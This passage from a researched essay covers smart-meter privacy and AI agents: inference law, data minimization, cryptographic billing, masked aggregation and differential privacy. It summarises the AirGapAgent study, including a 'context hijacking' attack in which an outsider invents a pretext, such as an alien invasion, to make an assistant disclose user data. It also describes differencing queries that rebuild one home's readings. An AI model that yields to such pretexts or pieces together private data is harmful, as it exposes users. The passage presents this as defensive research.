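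In May 2026, EU governments confirmed a compromise text for a separate omnibus amending the AI Act, including changes to its list of prohibited practices, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Parliament adopted it in June, leaving only the governments' final approval, as iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reports. Neither account mentions any weakening of the emotion or biometric bans.

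### Inferences as personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act regulates inferences after a business has drawn them. It counts an inference as personal information if the business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, behavior, abilities or similar traits.

In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see such inferences, including those the business generated itself, even if it drew them from public records. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm it used.

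Under this definition, an agent that briefly considered whether a house was empty would probably not create personal information of this kind, but one that saved "often away" to a customer's profile would. The customer could then ask to see the entry and have it corrected, but might not be able to have it deleted, because the right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the person.

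California does not ban these inferences in general. Since January 2026, its regulations have required businesses to assess the risks before using automated processing to infer traits such as health, ability or behavior from systematic observation of workers, job applicants or students.

### Collecting and sharing meter data

American courts have also ruled on smart meters directly. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents of Naperville, Illinois, challenged meters that their city-owned utility had installed. The meters recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and residents could not opt out.

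A federal appeals court held that collecting residents' electricity readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable government searches. The judges reasoned that the readings reveal what happens inside a home. They did not accept that residents had given up this protection by "sharing" the data when they used electricity, since residents had no real choice.

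The city still won, because the court found the search reasonable. The utility collected the data to modernize the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the utility took readings more often or gave the police easier access. They did not consider whether better methods for interpreting the same readings would also matter.

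A case in Sacramento shows why the promise about the police mattered. For more than a decade, the city's public electricity utility searched its customers' data at the police's request, looking for homes where people might be growing cannabis. It had about 650,000 customers and passed on more than 33,000 tips about homes with supposedly high electricity use. High use is weak evidence of a crime, because air conditioning or medical equipment can also cause it.

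The Asian American Liberation Network and two individuals sued, and in November 2025 a California court ruled that the program was illegal. State law allows public utilities to share such data only in limited circumstances, and the utility had relied on an exception for ongoing investigations. The judge held that regularly requesting data on whole zip codes, with no report of a crime, was not an investigation. The court rejected a separate claim that the program was an unreasonable search under the state constitution.

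The petitioners won under a law about disclosure, so the ruling did not decide whether the utility could search the same readings for signs of cannabis growing and keep the results to itself. The Fourth Amendment argument from Naperville applies to public utilities, but not to a private company acting on its own.

### Whether to regulate conclusions or uses

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people provide much better than it protects people from the conclusions others draw about them. People can usually see and correct their address, for instance, but have little power to challenge a company's opinion that they are a bad risk.

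"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes new duties for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person affected could challenge the result afterwards.

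An insurer that used the illness detector described earlier would struggle to give any of the three explanations. It would have to defend using electricity readings to judge health and admit that most of the customers it flagged were not ill.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum give another reason to examine how companies reach conclusions. They criticize studies that force a complex trait to fit whatever data is easy to get, such as one that looked for signs of depression in the colors of people's social media photos. They also describe "proxy hopping", in which a system bases one inference on another. For example, a system might infer from a load trace that someone used a kettle, from the kettle that a resident can't sleep, and from the sleeplessness that the resident is ill. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 51% of the time.

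Others think that the law should not restrict what people conclude. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the principle that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The principle fits many everyday cases. A neighbor who sees dark windows for a week and concludes that the family is away has wronged nobody. If the neighbor tells a burglar, the principle still allows us to object on other grounds.

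The legal scholar Daniel Solove supports a similar policy for a different reason in *Data Is What Data Does* (2023). He argues that companies can infer sensitive facts from so much ordinary data that the distinction between sensitive and other data is unworkable, so the law should instead regulate according to harm and risk. Engelmann and Nissenbaum are reluctant to give up the categories, partly because they think people exaggerate what AI can reliably infer. But they agree that a law cannot rely on the type of data alone.

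The difficulty of enforcing a ban on inferences is a strong argument for regulating use instead. To obey such a ban, a company would have to know when its agent had drawn a forbidden conclusion, and there may be no record of that. A ban could also make the agent worse at its job. If the billing agent could not consider that a family was away, it might report a faulty meter and send an engineer to an empty house.

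But harmful use can be just as hard to detect, for instance when an insurer raises premiums without giving a reason. Harm can also come long after a conclusion is drawn, and from someone other than whoever drew it. A list of homes that are often empty is dangerous to keep even if the supplier never uses it, because a thief or a future owner of the company might use it.

The two sides overlap. Wachter and Mittelstadt would not make companies justify every inference, since the duties they propose depend partly on how a company plans to use it. Regulating use, in turn, requires somebody to check whether the inference was sound. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a company should have to justify its inferences in advance or answer for harm afterwards. Justifying inferences in advance is reasonable for an insurer with one detector, but much harder for a supplier whose agent may ask a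 new question about every customer.

It may be more practical to regulate what agents keep and pass on, since software can inspect both and most of the harm comes after the inference is made. Under such a rule, the billing agent could consider that the family was away when explaining the low bill, but it would need permission to add "away in August" to the customer's file or to tell the marketing department.

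## Giving the holder less data

Rules about what an agent may conclude still leave it holding the data. With data minimization, an organization identifies the least data a task requires and withholds the rest from the agent. Flat-rate billing, for example, requires only one monthly usage total from each home.

The task itself limits how far this can go. Let X be the readings, T(X) the answer that the task requires, and t(X) the reduced data that the supplier receives. If the supplier can calculate T(X) from t(X), the data-processing inequality gives

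I(T(X); Y) ≤ I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where Y is the sensitive attribute. Minimization brings the middle term closer to the left one but can never push it below. If a home that normally uses 250 kilowatt-hours a month suddenly uses 90, it was probably empty for part of the month, and the supplier can't send a correct bill without knowing the 90.

### Longer reading intervals

The simplest way to withhold detail is to read the meter less often. In one-minute readings, a 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes stands out at its full power. A longer interval averages the 100 watt-hours it uses over more time, so the kettle stands out less.

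| Reading interval | What the kettle adds to the average |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,200 watts |
| 15 minutes | 400 watts |
| 30 minutes | 200 watts |
| 1 hour | 100 watts |
| 1 day | 4 watts |

These figures assume the whole run falls within one interval. If it spans two half-hour readings, it might add 67 watts to one and 133 to the next.

Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, found that an appliance becomes harder to detect once the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance is on. This is expected when readings are averages, because a run that lasts at least two intervals always contains one complete interval, so at least one reading includes the appliance's full power. A shorter run may not fill any interval, in which case every reading understates the appliance's power. The limit is therefore 90 seconds for a kettle that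 runs for three minutes and 45 minutes for a 90-minute dishwasher cycle. With coarser readings, an observer mostly misses events rather than misjudging them. The size of the events that remain detectable can still be estimated fairly reliably, according to *Influence of data granularity on nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (2014).

Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) tested 11 classifiers on half-hourly data in *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*. They scored each classifier by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting that an appliance is present and for detecting that it is absent. These are the best scores for some of the appliances.

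| Appliance | Dataset | Best macro F1 at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Water heater | EDF, France | 0.84 |
| Dishwasher | EDF, France | 0.84 |
| Electric heater | EDF, France | 0.80 |
| Electric vehicle | EDF, France | 0.73 |
| Kettle | UK-DALE, Britain | 0.58 |
| Kettle | REFIT, Britain | 0.54 |

A coin toss would score about 0.47 for the REFIT kettle, so half-hourly readings hid its use well. But the comparison with the other appliances isn't quite fair. For the kettle, the classifiers had to decide from one day's readings whether somebody had used one. For the French homes, they had six months or a year of readings and only had to decide whether the household owned the appliance.

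Shortening the interval between readings from 30 minutes to one minute raised the strongest classifier's average score by 0.15. The team, which included Petralia and Charpentier of the French supplier EDF, recommended readings at least every 15 minutes so that suppliers could recognize more appliances. It also found that classifiers learned more from many homes than from long records of a few, which favors a company with millions of customers. Such a company doesn't need submeters either. *DeviceScope* (Petralia and Boniol, 2025) presents a method that trains only on which households own an appliance and can then estimate when the appliance ran.

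Auxiliary information can make up for some of the missing detail. In *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used half-hourly readings and a short questionnaire to divide a home's monthly electricity among nine categories, such as cooking and washing. In one Irish home, the estimated shares were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points without the questionnaire and 3.2 with it, but the questionnaire alone gave an error of 3.3. The reference values were themselves estimates from the supplier's app.

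A British house with submeters provides better evidence. The questionnaire cut the average error for its four separately metered categories from 9.6 to 5.4 points. Most of the benefit came from the list of appliances, which a supplier's agent might be able to assemble from customer emails. But the list doesn't show how people use their appliances. In another house, Nanjundamurthy and colleagues overestimated the electricity consumption of a rarely used washing machine ninefold. Half-hourly readings therefore give some protection to the details of short activities, even when the holder knows which appliances a household owns.

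### What coarse readings still reveal

Occupancy is harder to hide than kettles, because people who are at home usually raise the load for hours. Becker and Kleiminger (2017), in *Exploring zero-training algorithms for occupancy detection based on smart meter measurements*, detected it from half-hourly readings with a method that needs no training. The method keeps a running average and updates it with each new reading:

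new average = 0.05 × reading + 0.95 × old average.

The method marks the home as occupied if the reading is at or above the average. Becker and Kleiminger first smoothed the readings and took their logarithms, and assumed that people who were home in the evening stayed overnight.

The table gives results for three datasets. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, even if the home is nearly always occupied.

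| Homes | Accuracy of always guessing "occupied" | Accuracy of the method | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in Canada | 65% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Two in the United States | 77% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Five in Switzerland | 82% | 70% | 0.20 |

Chen, Barker and colleagues used the American homes to test their threshold rule. On the same half-hourly data, that rule had a coefficient of 0.55. The Swiss homes were much harder, partly because most were occupied nearly all the time.

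Becker and Kleiminger conclude that coarse readings worked about as well as fine ones in two of the three datasets. But their evidence for the fine readings is doubtful. For the Canadian home they report an accuracy of 74% and a coefficient of 0.78, but at that accuracy the coefficient could be at most about 0.59. The half-hourly results don't depend on those figures and still show that a half-hour interval does not reliably hide when people are out.

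The same method would probably miss a long holiday. After a day of absence, the level from before the family left makes up only 8.5% of the running average, so the refrigerator switching on could look like somebody coming home. *Unsupervised Holiday Detection from Low-resolution Smart Metering Data* (Eibl, Burkhart and Engel) also found that occupancy methods need adapting before they can detect holidays, and developed a separate method. *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (Brilland, Matheron and colleagues, 2023) combined several techniques to find periods of vacancy in low-frequency data and reports encouraging results.

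In the billing example, the agent would not need any of these methods. If the home's daily total fell from 9 kilowatt-hours to 3 on a Saturday and stayed there for two weeks, the agent could reasonably conclude from those 14 totals that the family was away. Daily readings hide when people come and go during the day, but they still reveal a two-week absence.

Lasting facts about a household can be inferred from readings at even longer intervals. In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) collected 15-minute readings from 1,589 homes in Upper Austria, 1,208 of which had sufficiently complete data. They trained classifiers to recognize eight traits and tested them on single weeks of readings from homes that were not in the training data. They then summed neighboring readings over longer and longer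 intervals until each week was a single total.

Accuracy barely changed as the interval between readings grew from 15 minutes to one hour, dropped between two hours and one day, and then levelled off. For example, the Matthews coefficient for recognizing a family household was 0.57 with 15-minute readings and 0.54 with hourly ones. For recognizing an apartment, a large home or heating by heat pump, it fell from about 0.65 at 15 minutes to roughly 0.36 at the coarsest intervals. Large homes tend to use more electricity, and adding up the readings preserves the total. Recognizing swimming pools depended more on the pattern of use within the day.

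So a regulator that replaced 15-minute readings with hourly ones would give households almost no protection against this kind of profiling. Replacing daily readings with weekly ones would also add little protection, although it would hide which days a home was empty.

### Calculating the bill at home

Longer intervals between readings conflict with tariffs that charge more at busy times, because the supplier has to know when a household used its electricity. *Smart Grid Communications* (2011) describes a compromise that splits the data into infrequent readings under the customer's name, for billing, and frequent anonymous readings, for technical work. But this relies on nobody matching the two sets, and attackers have often linked anonymous load traces.

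Alfredo Rial and George Danezis proposed a stronger solution in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (2011). The customer's own equipment calculates the bill and proves to the supplier that the result is correct. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The meter locks each reading inside a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, and signs it. The supplier receives the commitments. The readings go only to a device that the customer controls, such as a phone.
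2. The supplier publishes a price for each half hour.
3. The customer's device multiplies each reading by its price and adds up the results.
4. The device sends the supplier the bill and a proof.
5. The supplier checks the proof against the signed commitments and the published prices.

Suppose a home uses 0.1, 1.1 and 0.2 kilowatt-hours in three half hours, at prices of 20, 40 and 20 pence per kilowatt-hour. The bill is 2 + 44 + 4 = 50 pence, and the supplier learns only that total.

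For fixed prices like these, a standard tool called a Pedersen commitment is enough. The meter commits to a reading x₁ by choosing a random number r₁ and calculating

C₁ = g^(x₁) × h^(r₁),

where g and h are public constants in a suitable mathematical group. Raising each commitment to the power of its price and multiplying the results gives

C₁^(p₁) × C₂^(p₂) × … = g^b × h^r,

where b = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … is the bill and r = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … is the same sum for the random numbers. The device sends b and r, and the supplier checks that the two sides match. If the price depends on how much the household has already used, the device needs a more elaborate zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

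This protection does not weaken as the holder becomes more capable. Because r₁ is random, the commitment C₁ is equally compatible with every possible reading, so no amount of computation can extract the right one. The supplier's assurance that the bill is correct is weaker, because it depends on discrete logarithms being hard to calculate. If somebody found a fast way to calculate them, customers could cheat on their bills, but their readings would stay hidden.

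The bill can still reveal individual readings. A supplier could set the price to zero in every half hour but one, and the bill would then reveal that half hour's reading. It could also choose prices of 1, 10,000 and 100,000,000 units, so that the digits of the bill showed three readings one after another. To prevent this, the customer's device would have to reject such tariffs, or a regulator would have to approve the prices.

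The design also withholds data that suppliers use for other work. A billing agent could confirm that a low bill was correct but could not explain it. If the customer disputed the bill, the device could open the commitments for the half hours in question and leave the rest sealed. Ofgem wanted half-hourly readings for settlement, which needs each supplier's total across its customers. The supplier could get that total from the combined readings of many homes without seeing each home's readings.

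Other tasks can run in the home in the same way. Becker and Kleiminger wanted to detect occupancy so that a heating system could turn down when people went out. Their method needs little enough computation to run inside the house, so the thermostat can use the result without the supplier receiving it.

### Deleting readings and letting customers choose

The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data in identifiable form for no longer than necessary for its purpose. Deleting old readings prevents a supplier from analyzing them with future models and leaves an attacker less data for linking pseudonyms.

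Short retention protects much less against inferences an agent draws as the data arrives. The running-average method needs only the latest reading and one stored number, so a supplier could delete every reading within the hour and still track when a home was occupied. Radovanovic and colleagues needed just one week to guess a household's traits.

Customers can also decide how much data to share. In 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to make smart meters compulsory after privacy objections. The revised law let households decline a smart meter or have its remote reading turned off. Other households' meters were read every two months by default, and more detailed readings generally required the customer's permission.

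In Britain, households covered by Ofgem's newer rules now share half-hourly readings unless they opt out to daily ones. The Austrian results suggest that this option is worthwhile, because most of the loss in accuracy happens between those two intervals. The Dutch default protected people who did nothing, but the British option protects only those who know about it and use it, and they may lose access to tariffs that are cheaper at quiet times.

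### Filters for agents

For an agent that works with text, the equivalent of lengthening the interval between readings is a filter that passes on only the facts a task needs.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter for a personal assistant that deals with outside companies. The user's data is a list of labelled facts, such as a name, a phone number and a peanut allergy. The user first states the task, such as booking a table. One language model, the minimizer, then reads the whole list and selects the facts that suit the task. A second model talks to the restaurant and sees only those facts. If the restaurant asks for another fact, the assistant has to ask the user.

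The minimizer finishes before the outsider's message arrives and never receives it, which matters because the outsider may lie. Bagdasarian and colleagues describe an attack they call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a situation that seems to justify more disclosure, such as an alien invasion in which the user's data will help save Earth.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design with invented user profiles. When the other party asked plainly, an ordinary agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but after a single hijacking message it protected only 45%. With the filter, it protected 97% under the same attack. They report only a small loss in how well the agent did its tasks. The remaining failures depend on how well the minimizer identifies what a task needs.

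The filter protects the user from the restaurant, but the minimizer still reads everything. For a supplier worried about its own agent, this only moves the problem to another model. This can still help, because the minimizer has one narrow job, doesn't communicate with outsiders and doesn't need to remember what it read.

Filtering also limits the auxiliary information that the main agent can combine with its data. In the billing example, the agent can check the arithmetic of a bill without the customer's email about engineer visits. If a filter withheld that email, one low reading would raise the agent's probability that the home was empty to 0.75 instead of 0.98.

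*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) tries to measure how little personal data a model needs. People often add personal details to a prompt because they expect a better answer, but often they don't get one. The method tests versions of the prompt, starting with those that disclose least, until one produces a good enough answer. Somebody who asks for a week of dinner recipes and mentions a divorce, a diagnosis and a nut allergy might find that only the allergy improves the answer.

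The result depends on which model answers, since one model may need a detail that another does not. The search has to try versions of the prompt and judge the answers, so it is better suited to setting a standard than to everyday use. The judging is also a weak point, because the same work found gaps in the common practice of asking a language model to assess privacy and usefulness.

### Tools that return answers

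A supplier can avoid relying on a model's judgment by giving its agent narrower tools. The billing agent could have a tool called "check bill" instead of one that runs any database query. Ordinary software would read the meter data, apply the tariff and return "correct" or "overcharged by £4.10", so the agent would never see a load trace.

The idea of building such limits into the data system is older than agents. Lahjouji and Colaco trace it to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the person's consent to data and check both whenever somebody requests it. They point out that ordinary files usually have no such controls, so an agent that can open a spreadsheet can read all of it. Exporting meter data to a file to make it easier for the agent to use would remove these controls.

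A narrow tool can still reveal more than its designer intended. Suppose a tool returns a home's total electricity use between any two times. An agent could request the total for each half hour in turn and rebuild the whole load trace. Restricting the tool to complete billing months would prevent this, but it could then no longer answer questions about a particular day.

### Where minimization fails

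Some tasks require the same data that reveals the sensitive attribute. An agent explaining a low bill must be able to consider whether the family was away. The proposed service that monitors whether a woman with dementia boils her kettle needs to know when the kettle ran. Withholding the data in these cases means giving up the task, or at least moving it into the home, where the family controls the result.

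Minimization also needs a defined task. AirGapAgent works because the user asks for a restaurant booking before anyone else is involved. If the user instead tells an assistant to "keep my household running smoothly", almost any fact might become useful. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* describes how some developers are building proactive agents that watch what people do and predict what they will want next. Such an agent could split its work into small tasks and request data for each one. But the part that plans the work would still need a broad view of the user's data, and an agent with a memory could combine the data from separate tasks.

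Removing a fact leaves the other facts that imply it, and this is the hardest failure to fix. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* gives the example of Alice, who asks a language model to help her write a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet the model may infer something about all three. A filter could remove her name and her employer's, but not the request for sick leave, because the model needs it to write the email.

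A restaurant booking has the same problem. A filter might correctly withhold the user's religion and pass on that the user eats no pork and drinks no alcohol. The restaurant, or its agent, could then guess the religion. To prevent this, the filter would have to check what a recipient with broad general knowledge could infer from each combination of facts, instead of whether each fact suits the task.

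People can't be expected to do this checking themselves. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* cites evidence that users struggle to predict what a model can infer from their text. A capable minimizer might do better, and could suggest vaguer wording where deletion is impossible. But greater capability also helps the recipient, since a model that needs fewer details to complete a task can often infer more from the details that remain.

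## Aggregation and differential privacy

For tasks that concern many people at once, such as settlement, the holder may not need any individual's data. Aggregation means releasing totals over many homes or people instead of individual readings. But a supplier that computes the totals itself must first collect the individual readings, and could then analyze them for other purposes.

### Masks that cancel

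Meters can prevent this by adding a secret random number, called a mask, to each reading before sending it. If all the homes' masks add up to zero, the supplier can calculate the correct total without learning any single reading.

| Home | Reading (kWh) | Mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 |
| B | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| C | 0.2 | −3 | −2.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

To create the masks, each pair of meters agrees on a secret number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Here A and B share 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 1. A adds 5 and 2, B subtracts 5 and adds 1, and C subtracts 2 and 1.

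Masks this small would reveal something about the readings. Real meters use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a masked reading looks random. Even a more capable agent can learn nothing from it without breaking the cryptography that generates the masks.

*DREAM* (Acs and Castelluccia, 2012) describes such a scheme for electricity meters. Each pair of meters sets up a shared key once and derives new numbers from it in every period. Each meter picks a random subset of its possible partners every time, so a supplier that secretly controls some of the meters can't predict which ones it needs to unmask a reading. If it controlled half the meters in a group of 100 and each meter used about 30 partners, its chance of unmasking a given reading would be roughly one in 50 million.

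If a broken connection stops C's message from arriving, the masks of A and B no longer cancel, and the supplier has to ask them for the numbers they shared with C. A dishonest supplier could falsely claim that C's message was lost, collect those numbers and use them to unmask it. Acs and Castelluccia therefore have every meter add another secret number to its message. In a second round, each meter reveals only the sum of that number and any missing masks, so the supplier can remove the secret numbers from the group's total but not from one home's message.

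Google uses related methods to collect statistics from phones. Earlier versions required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a version in which each phone sends its data in a single encrypted message. Small committees of phones help decrypt the total, with random noise added, but nobody can decrypt an individual message.

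### Subtracting one total from another

An exact total can still expose one home. Suppose a supplier's agent may request the total for any group of 50 or more homes. It learns that 100 homes on a street used 21.4 kilowatt-hours in a half hour, and that the 99 homes other than number 12 used 21.3. Number 12 therefore used 0.1. The agent could rebuild that home's load trace by repeating the two requests for every half hour. Statisticians call this a differencing attack.

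The agent need not intend this as an attack. During ordinary planning work, it might compare a street's total with the total for homes on the street that have no electric car, and only one home there might have an electric car.

Percentages can also reveal a hidden count. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the publisher hides the "high" category because it is too small, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

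A larger minimum group size would not stop an agent from working out one home's reading, since it can subtract the total for 999,999 homes from the total for a million. A system could refuse the second request because it had answered the first, but it can't check what the agent has learned elsewhere. If the agent already has 99 of the 100 readings in a group from another source, the group's total reveals the last one.

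### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy deals with this by making the release random. Let A be the procedure that produces a release, including any noise it adds. A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ only in one home's data, and any set S of possible results,

P(A(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D₂) ∈ S).

The number ε is the privacy budget. One home's data can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely when ε is 0.1, 2.72 times when it is 1, and 148 times when it is 5. Many systems allow a slightly weaker version, which adds a very small number δ to the right-hand side.

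By Bayes' rule, the release can multiply or divide an observer's odds about that home by at most e^ε. In the billing example, the agent began with a probability of 0.4 that the home was empty, and one low reading raised it to 0.75. From the same 0.4, a release with ε = 1 could raise the probability to at most 0.64 or lower it to no less than 0.20. Acs and Castelluccia calculate that an observer who starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question has at most an 88% chance of guessing correctly with ε = 2, 73% with ε = 1 and 52% with ε = 0.1.

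No analysis of the release can weaken this limit, however capable the observer is. Unlike a limit on mutual information, it doesn't rise when the observer has more auxiliary information, even if they know every other home's readings.

It assumes that the homes are independent. If two sisters' families always go on holiday together, evidence about either home is also evidence about the other. A release with a budget of ε could then multiply the odds that both families are away by as much as e^(2ε).

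### Adding noise to a total

The usual way to protect a total is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number x drawn from the distribution

p(x) = (1/2λ) × e^(−|x|/λ), with λ = Δ/ε.

Here Δ, called the sensitivity, is the most that one home can change the total. Small amounts of noise are most likely, and the probability falls exponentially on both sides of zero. If one home's data moves the true total by Δ, the probability density of any particular result changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/λ), which equals e^ε, the limit set by the definition.

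Suppose 1,000 homes use an average of 0.2 kilowatt-hours each in a half hour, for a total of 200. To limit any one home's influence, the system counts readings above 5 kilowatt-hours as 5. With ε = 1, λ is 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7 kilowatt-hours. This standard deviation is 3.5% of the total but about 70 times the 0.1 kilowatt-hours that the agent recovered by subtraction, so the noise would hide that amount.

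Lowering the cap reduces the noise but leaves out more of the electricity that homes use. A cap of 1 kilowatt-hour would cut the noise to a fifth, but a home charging a car at 7 kilowatts uses 3.5 kilowatt-hours in half an hour, so the total would leave out 2.5 kilowatt-hours.

Each further release uses more of the budget, because an observer can combine the releases. If a supplier published the same total many times with fresh noise, anyone could average the noise away. Under the basic composition rule, budgets add up. A day's 48 half-hourly releases with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 48, which makes the formal guarantee practically meaningless. To keep the whole day within ε = 1, the system must give each release 1/48 of the budget, which raises λ to 240.

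| Releases sharing ε = 1 | Homes | Typical total (kWh) | Standard deviation of the noise (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half hour | 1,000 | 200 | 7 |
| Every half hour for a day | 1,000 | 200 | 339 |
| Every half hour for a day | 1 million | 200,000 | 339 |
| Every half hour for a year | 1 million | 200,000 | 124,000 |

For 1,000 homes, the daily budget adds so much noise that every half-hourly total is useless. For a million homes, the noise is less than 0.2% of the total, because the amount of noise depends on the cap and the number of releases but not on the number of homes. Large suppliers could protect a day of settlement data with little loss of accuracy, but not a year of it under one budget. The table uses the simplest accounting method. More refined methods, which rely on δ, perform better because they let the noise grow roughly with the square root of the number of releases.

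### Noise in metering schemes

If the supplier adds the noise, it sees the exact total first. If each of 1,000 homes instead adds enough noise to protect its own reading, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 224 kilowatt-hours, which is more than the total itself.

In Acs and Castelluccia's scheme, each meter adds only a small share of the noise to its reading. The shares are random numbers drawn so that their sum follows exactly the intended Laplace distribution. One share is too small to hide a reading, so each meter also masks its message. The supplier sees only the total, which already contains the noise.

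A dishonest supplier could enroll fake meters that don't add their share of the noise. The real meters can compensate by adding more noise, but this makes the total less accurate. The supplier could also exaggerate the size of the group, so that each meter adds too little noise. To prevent this, Acs and Castelluccia suggest fixing the group size or giving each meter a certified list of the others.

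They tested the scheme on 3,000 simulated homes on a November weekday, with ε = 1 for each ten-minute reading. In random groups of 100 homes, the total was off by 13% on average. Grouping homes with similar daily use reduced the error to 7%, because no home then used far more than the rest. They set the noise by the highest reading in the group at each moment and assumed that the meters knew it in advance. A fixed cap would usually be higher and so add more noise. In the worked example, a group of 100 homes would have an average error of 25%.

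A budget of 1 every ten minutes adds up to 144 a day, which overstates the risk for most homes because the budget covers the largest change a home could make to the total, and ordinary activities make much smaller changes. In the worked example λ is 5, so a kettle run that uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours has an effective ε of 0.1/5 = 0.02. The release can therefore change the odds that the kettle ran by at most about 2%.

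A family's absence is harder to hide. If the family's use falls from 9 kilowatt-hours a day to 3, and the supplier publishes a total every half hour with ε = 1, the effective ε is 6/5 = 1.2 a day. After two weeks it reaches 16.8, which no longer usefully limits how much the totals can change an observer's odds that the family is away. This worst case assumes an observer who knows all the other readings, and the noise would normally hide much more.

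From the simulation, Acs and Castelluccia similarly concluded that their scheme could not reliably hide that people were home but could hide what they were doing. They also tested attackers who knew an appliance's exact pattern of power use and when people usually run it. For appliances that people switch on themselves, even the best of these attackers misjudged the starting time by at least 1.7 hours on average.

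Noise is a bigger problem for bills. Hale, Barooah and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Smart Metering*, tested their approach on real power data and calculated limits on how much the noise could change a customer's bill. If a meter added the noise from the worked example to each of a month's 1,440 half-hourly readings, the monthly total would have an error of about 268 kilowatt-hours, more than many homes use in a month. A supplier would need to get the exact bill another way, such as from a device in the home that calculates it.

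Rajagopalan and colleagues propose a different way to alter readings. Their method distorts the load trace so that it reveals as little as possible about a particular sensitive attribute, while keeping the average squared error below a set level. In their simplified model of electricity use, the best solution filters out the parts of the signal that carry little power. This can preserve much more detail than adding enough noise to hide any possible change. But the protection depends on a statistical model of how the readings relate to the attribute, and an agent may try to infer an attribute that nobody modeled.

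Choosing ε is also difficult. *Differential Privacy Techniques for Cyber Physical Systems* (Hassan, Rehmani and Chen, 2018) lists the balance between privacy and accuracy among the method's main weaknesses, noting that medical systems, for example, often need accurate readings.

### What the guarantee leaves open

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius suggested that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, proved in 2006 that no useful release can meet this standard.

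The proof relies on auxiliary information. Suppose a neighbor mentions that the Harris family uses 60 kilowatt-hours a month less than the street's average. Somebody who doesn't know the average learns little from this. If the supplier then publishes an average of 250, anyone who heard the remark knows that the Harrises use 190. The disclosure happens even if the supplier left the Harrises out of the average. Dwork showed that for any release from which people learn something new, there is some auxiliary information that would turn it into a disclosure about a person.

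Differential privacy therefore gives a weaker guarantee. It limits how much more an observer can learn about the Harrises when their data is included than when it is left out.

The gap matters most for patterns that hold across a population. The billing agent's calculation used the rates of low readings in empty half hours (90%) and occupied ones (20%). A researcher could estimate these rates from 10,000 volunteers and publish the underlying counts with ε = 1. The noise would typically change the 90% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A supplier could then apply the rates to a customer who never volunteered and infer that she was away. The volunteers' strong privacy guarantee would not prevent this inference.

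Defenders of differential privacy reply that learning such a pattern doesn't violate anybody's privacy. They argue that the customer lost no privacy because the study didn't use her data, and that a rule against learning general facts would forbid most of medicine and social science. Anthropic takes the same view in the rules for its research data. It argues that learning that some Claude users are looking for jobs reveals something about millions of people, and harms privacy only when the group is so small that belonging to it exposes someone.

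The objection is that taking the evidence from other people leaves the customer no better off. She cannot protect herself by refusing to take part, and nobody asked her permission. In 2014, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who agree to share their data make it possible to infer the same facts about the many who do not.

Separating learning the pattern from applying it resolves much of the disagreement. The supplier finds out where the customer is by combining the two published rates with her own readings, which it holds for billing. The rates alone do not reveal this. Anthropic's list of harms includes inferring a sensitive fact about an identifiable person from data that does not state it. Rules such as purpose limitation can govern that inference, but the privacy budget of the original study cannot.

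### Summaries written by language models

Language models can now produce statistics from text as well as from numbers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A model briefly describes each conversation, for example by its topic, under instructions to leave out private details.
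2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
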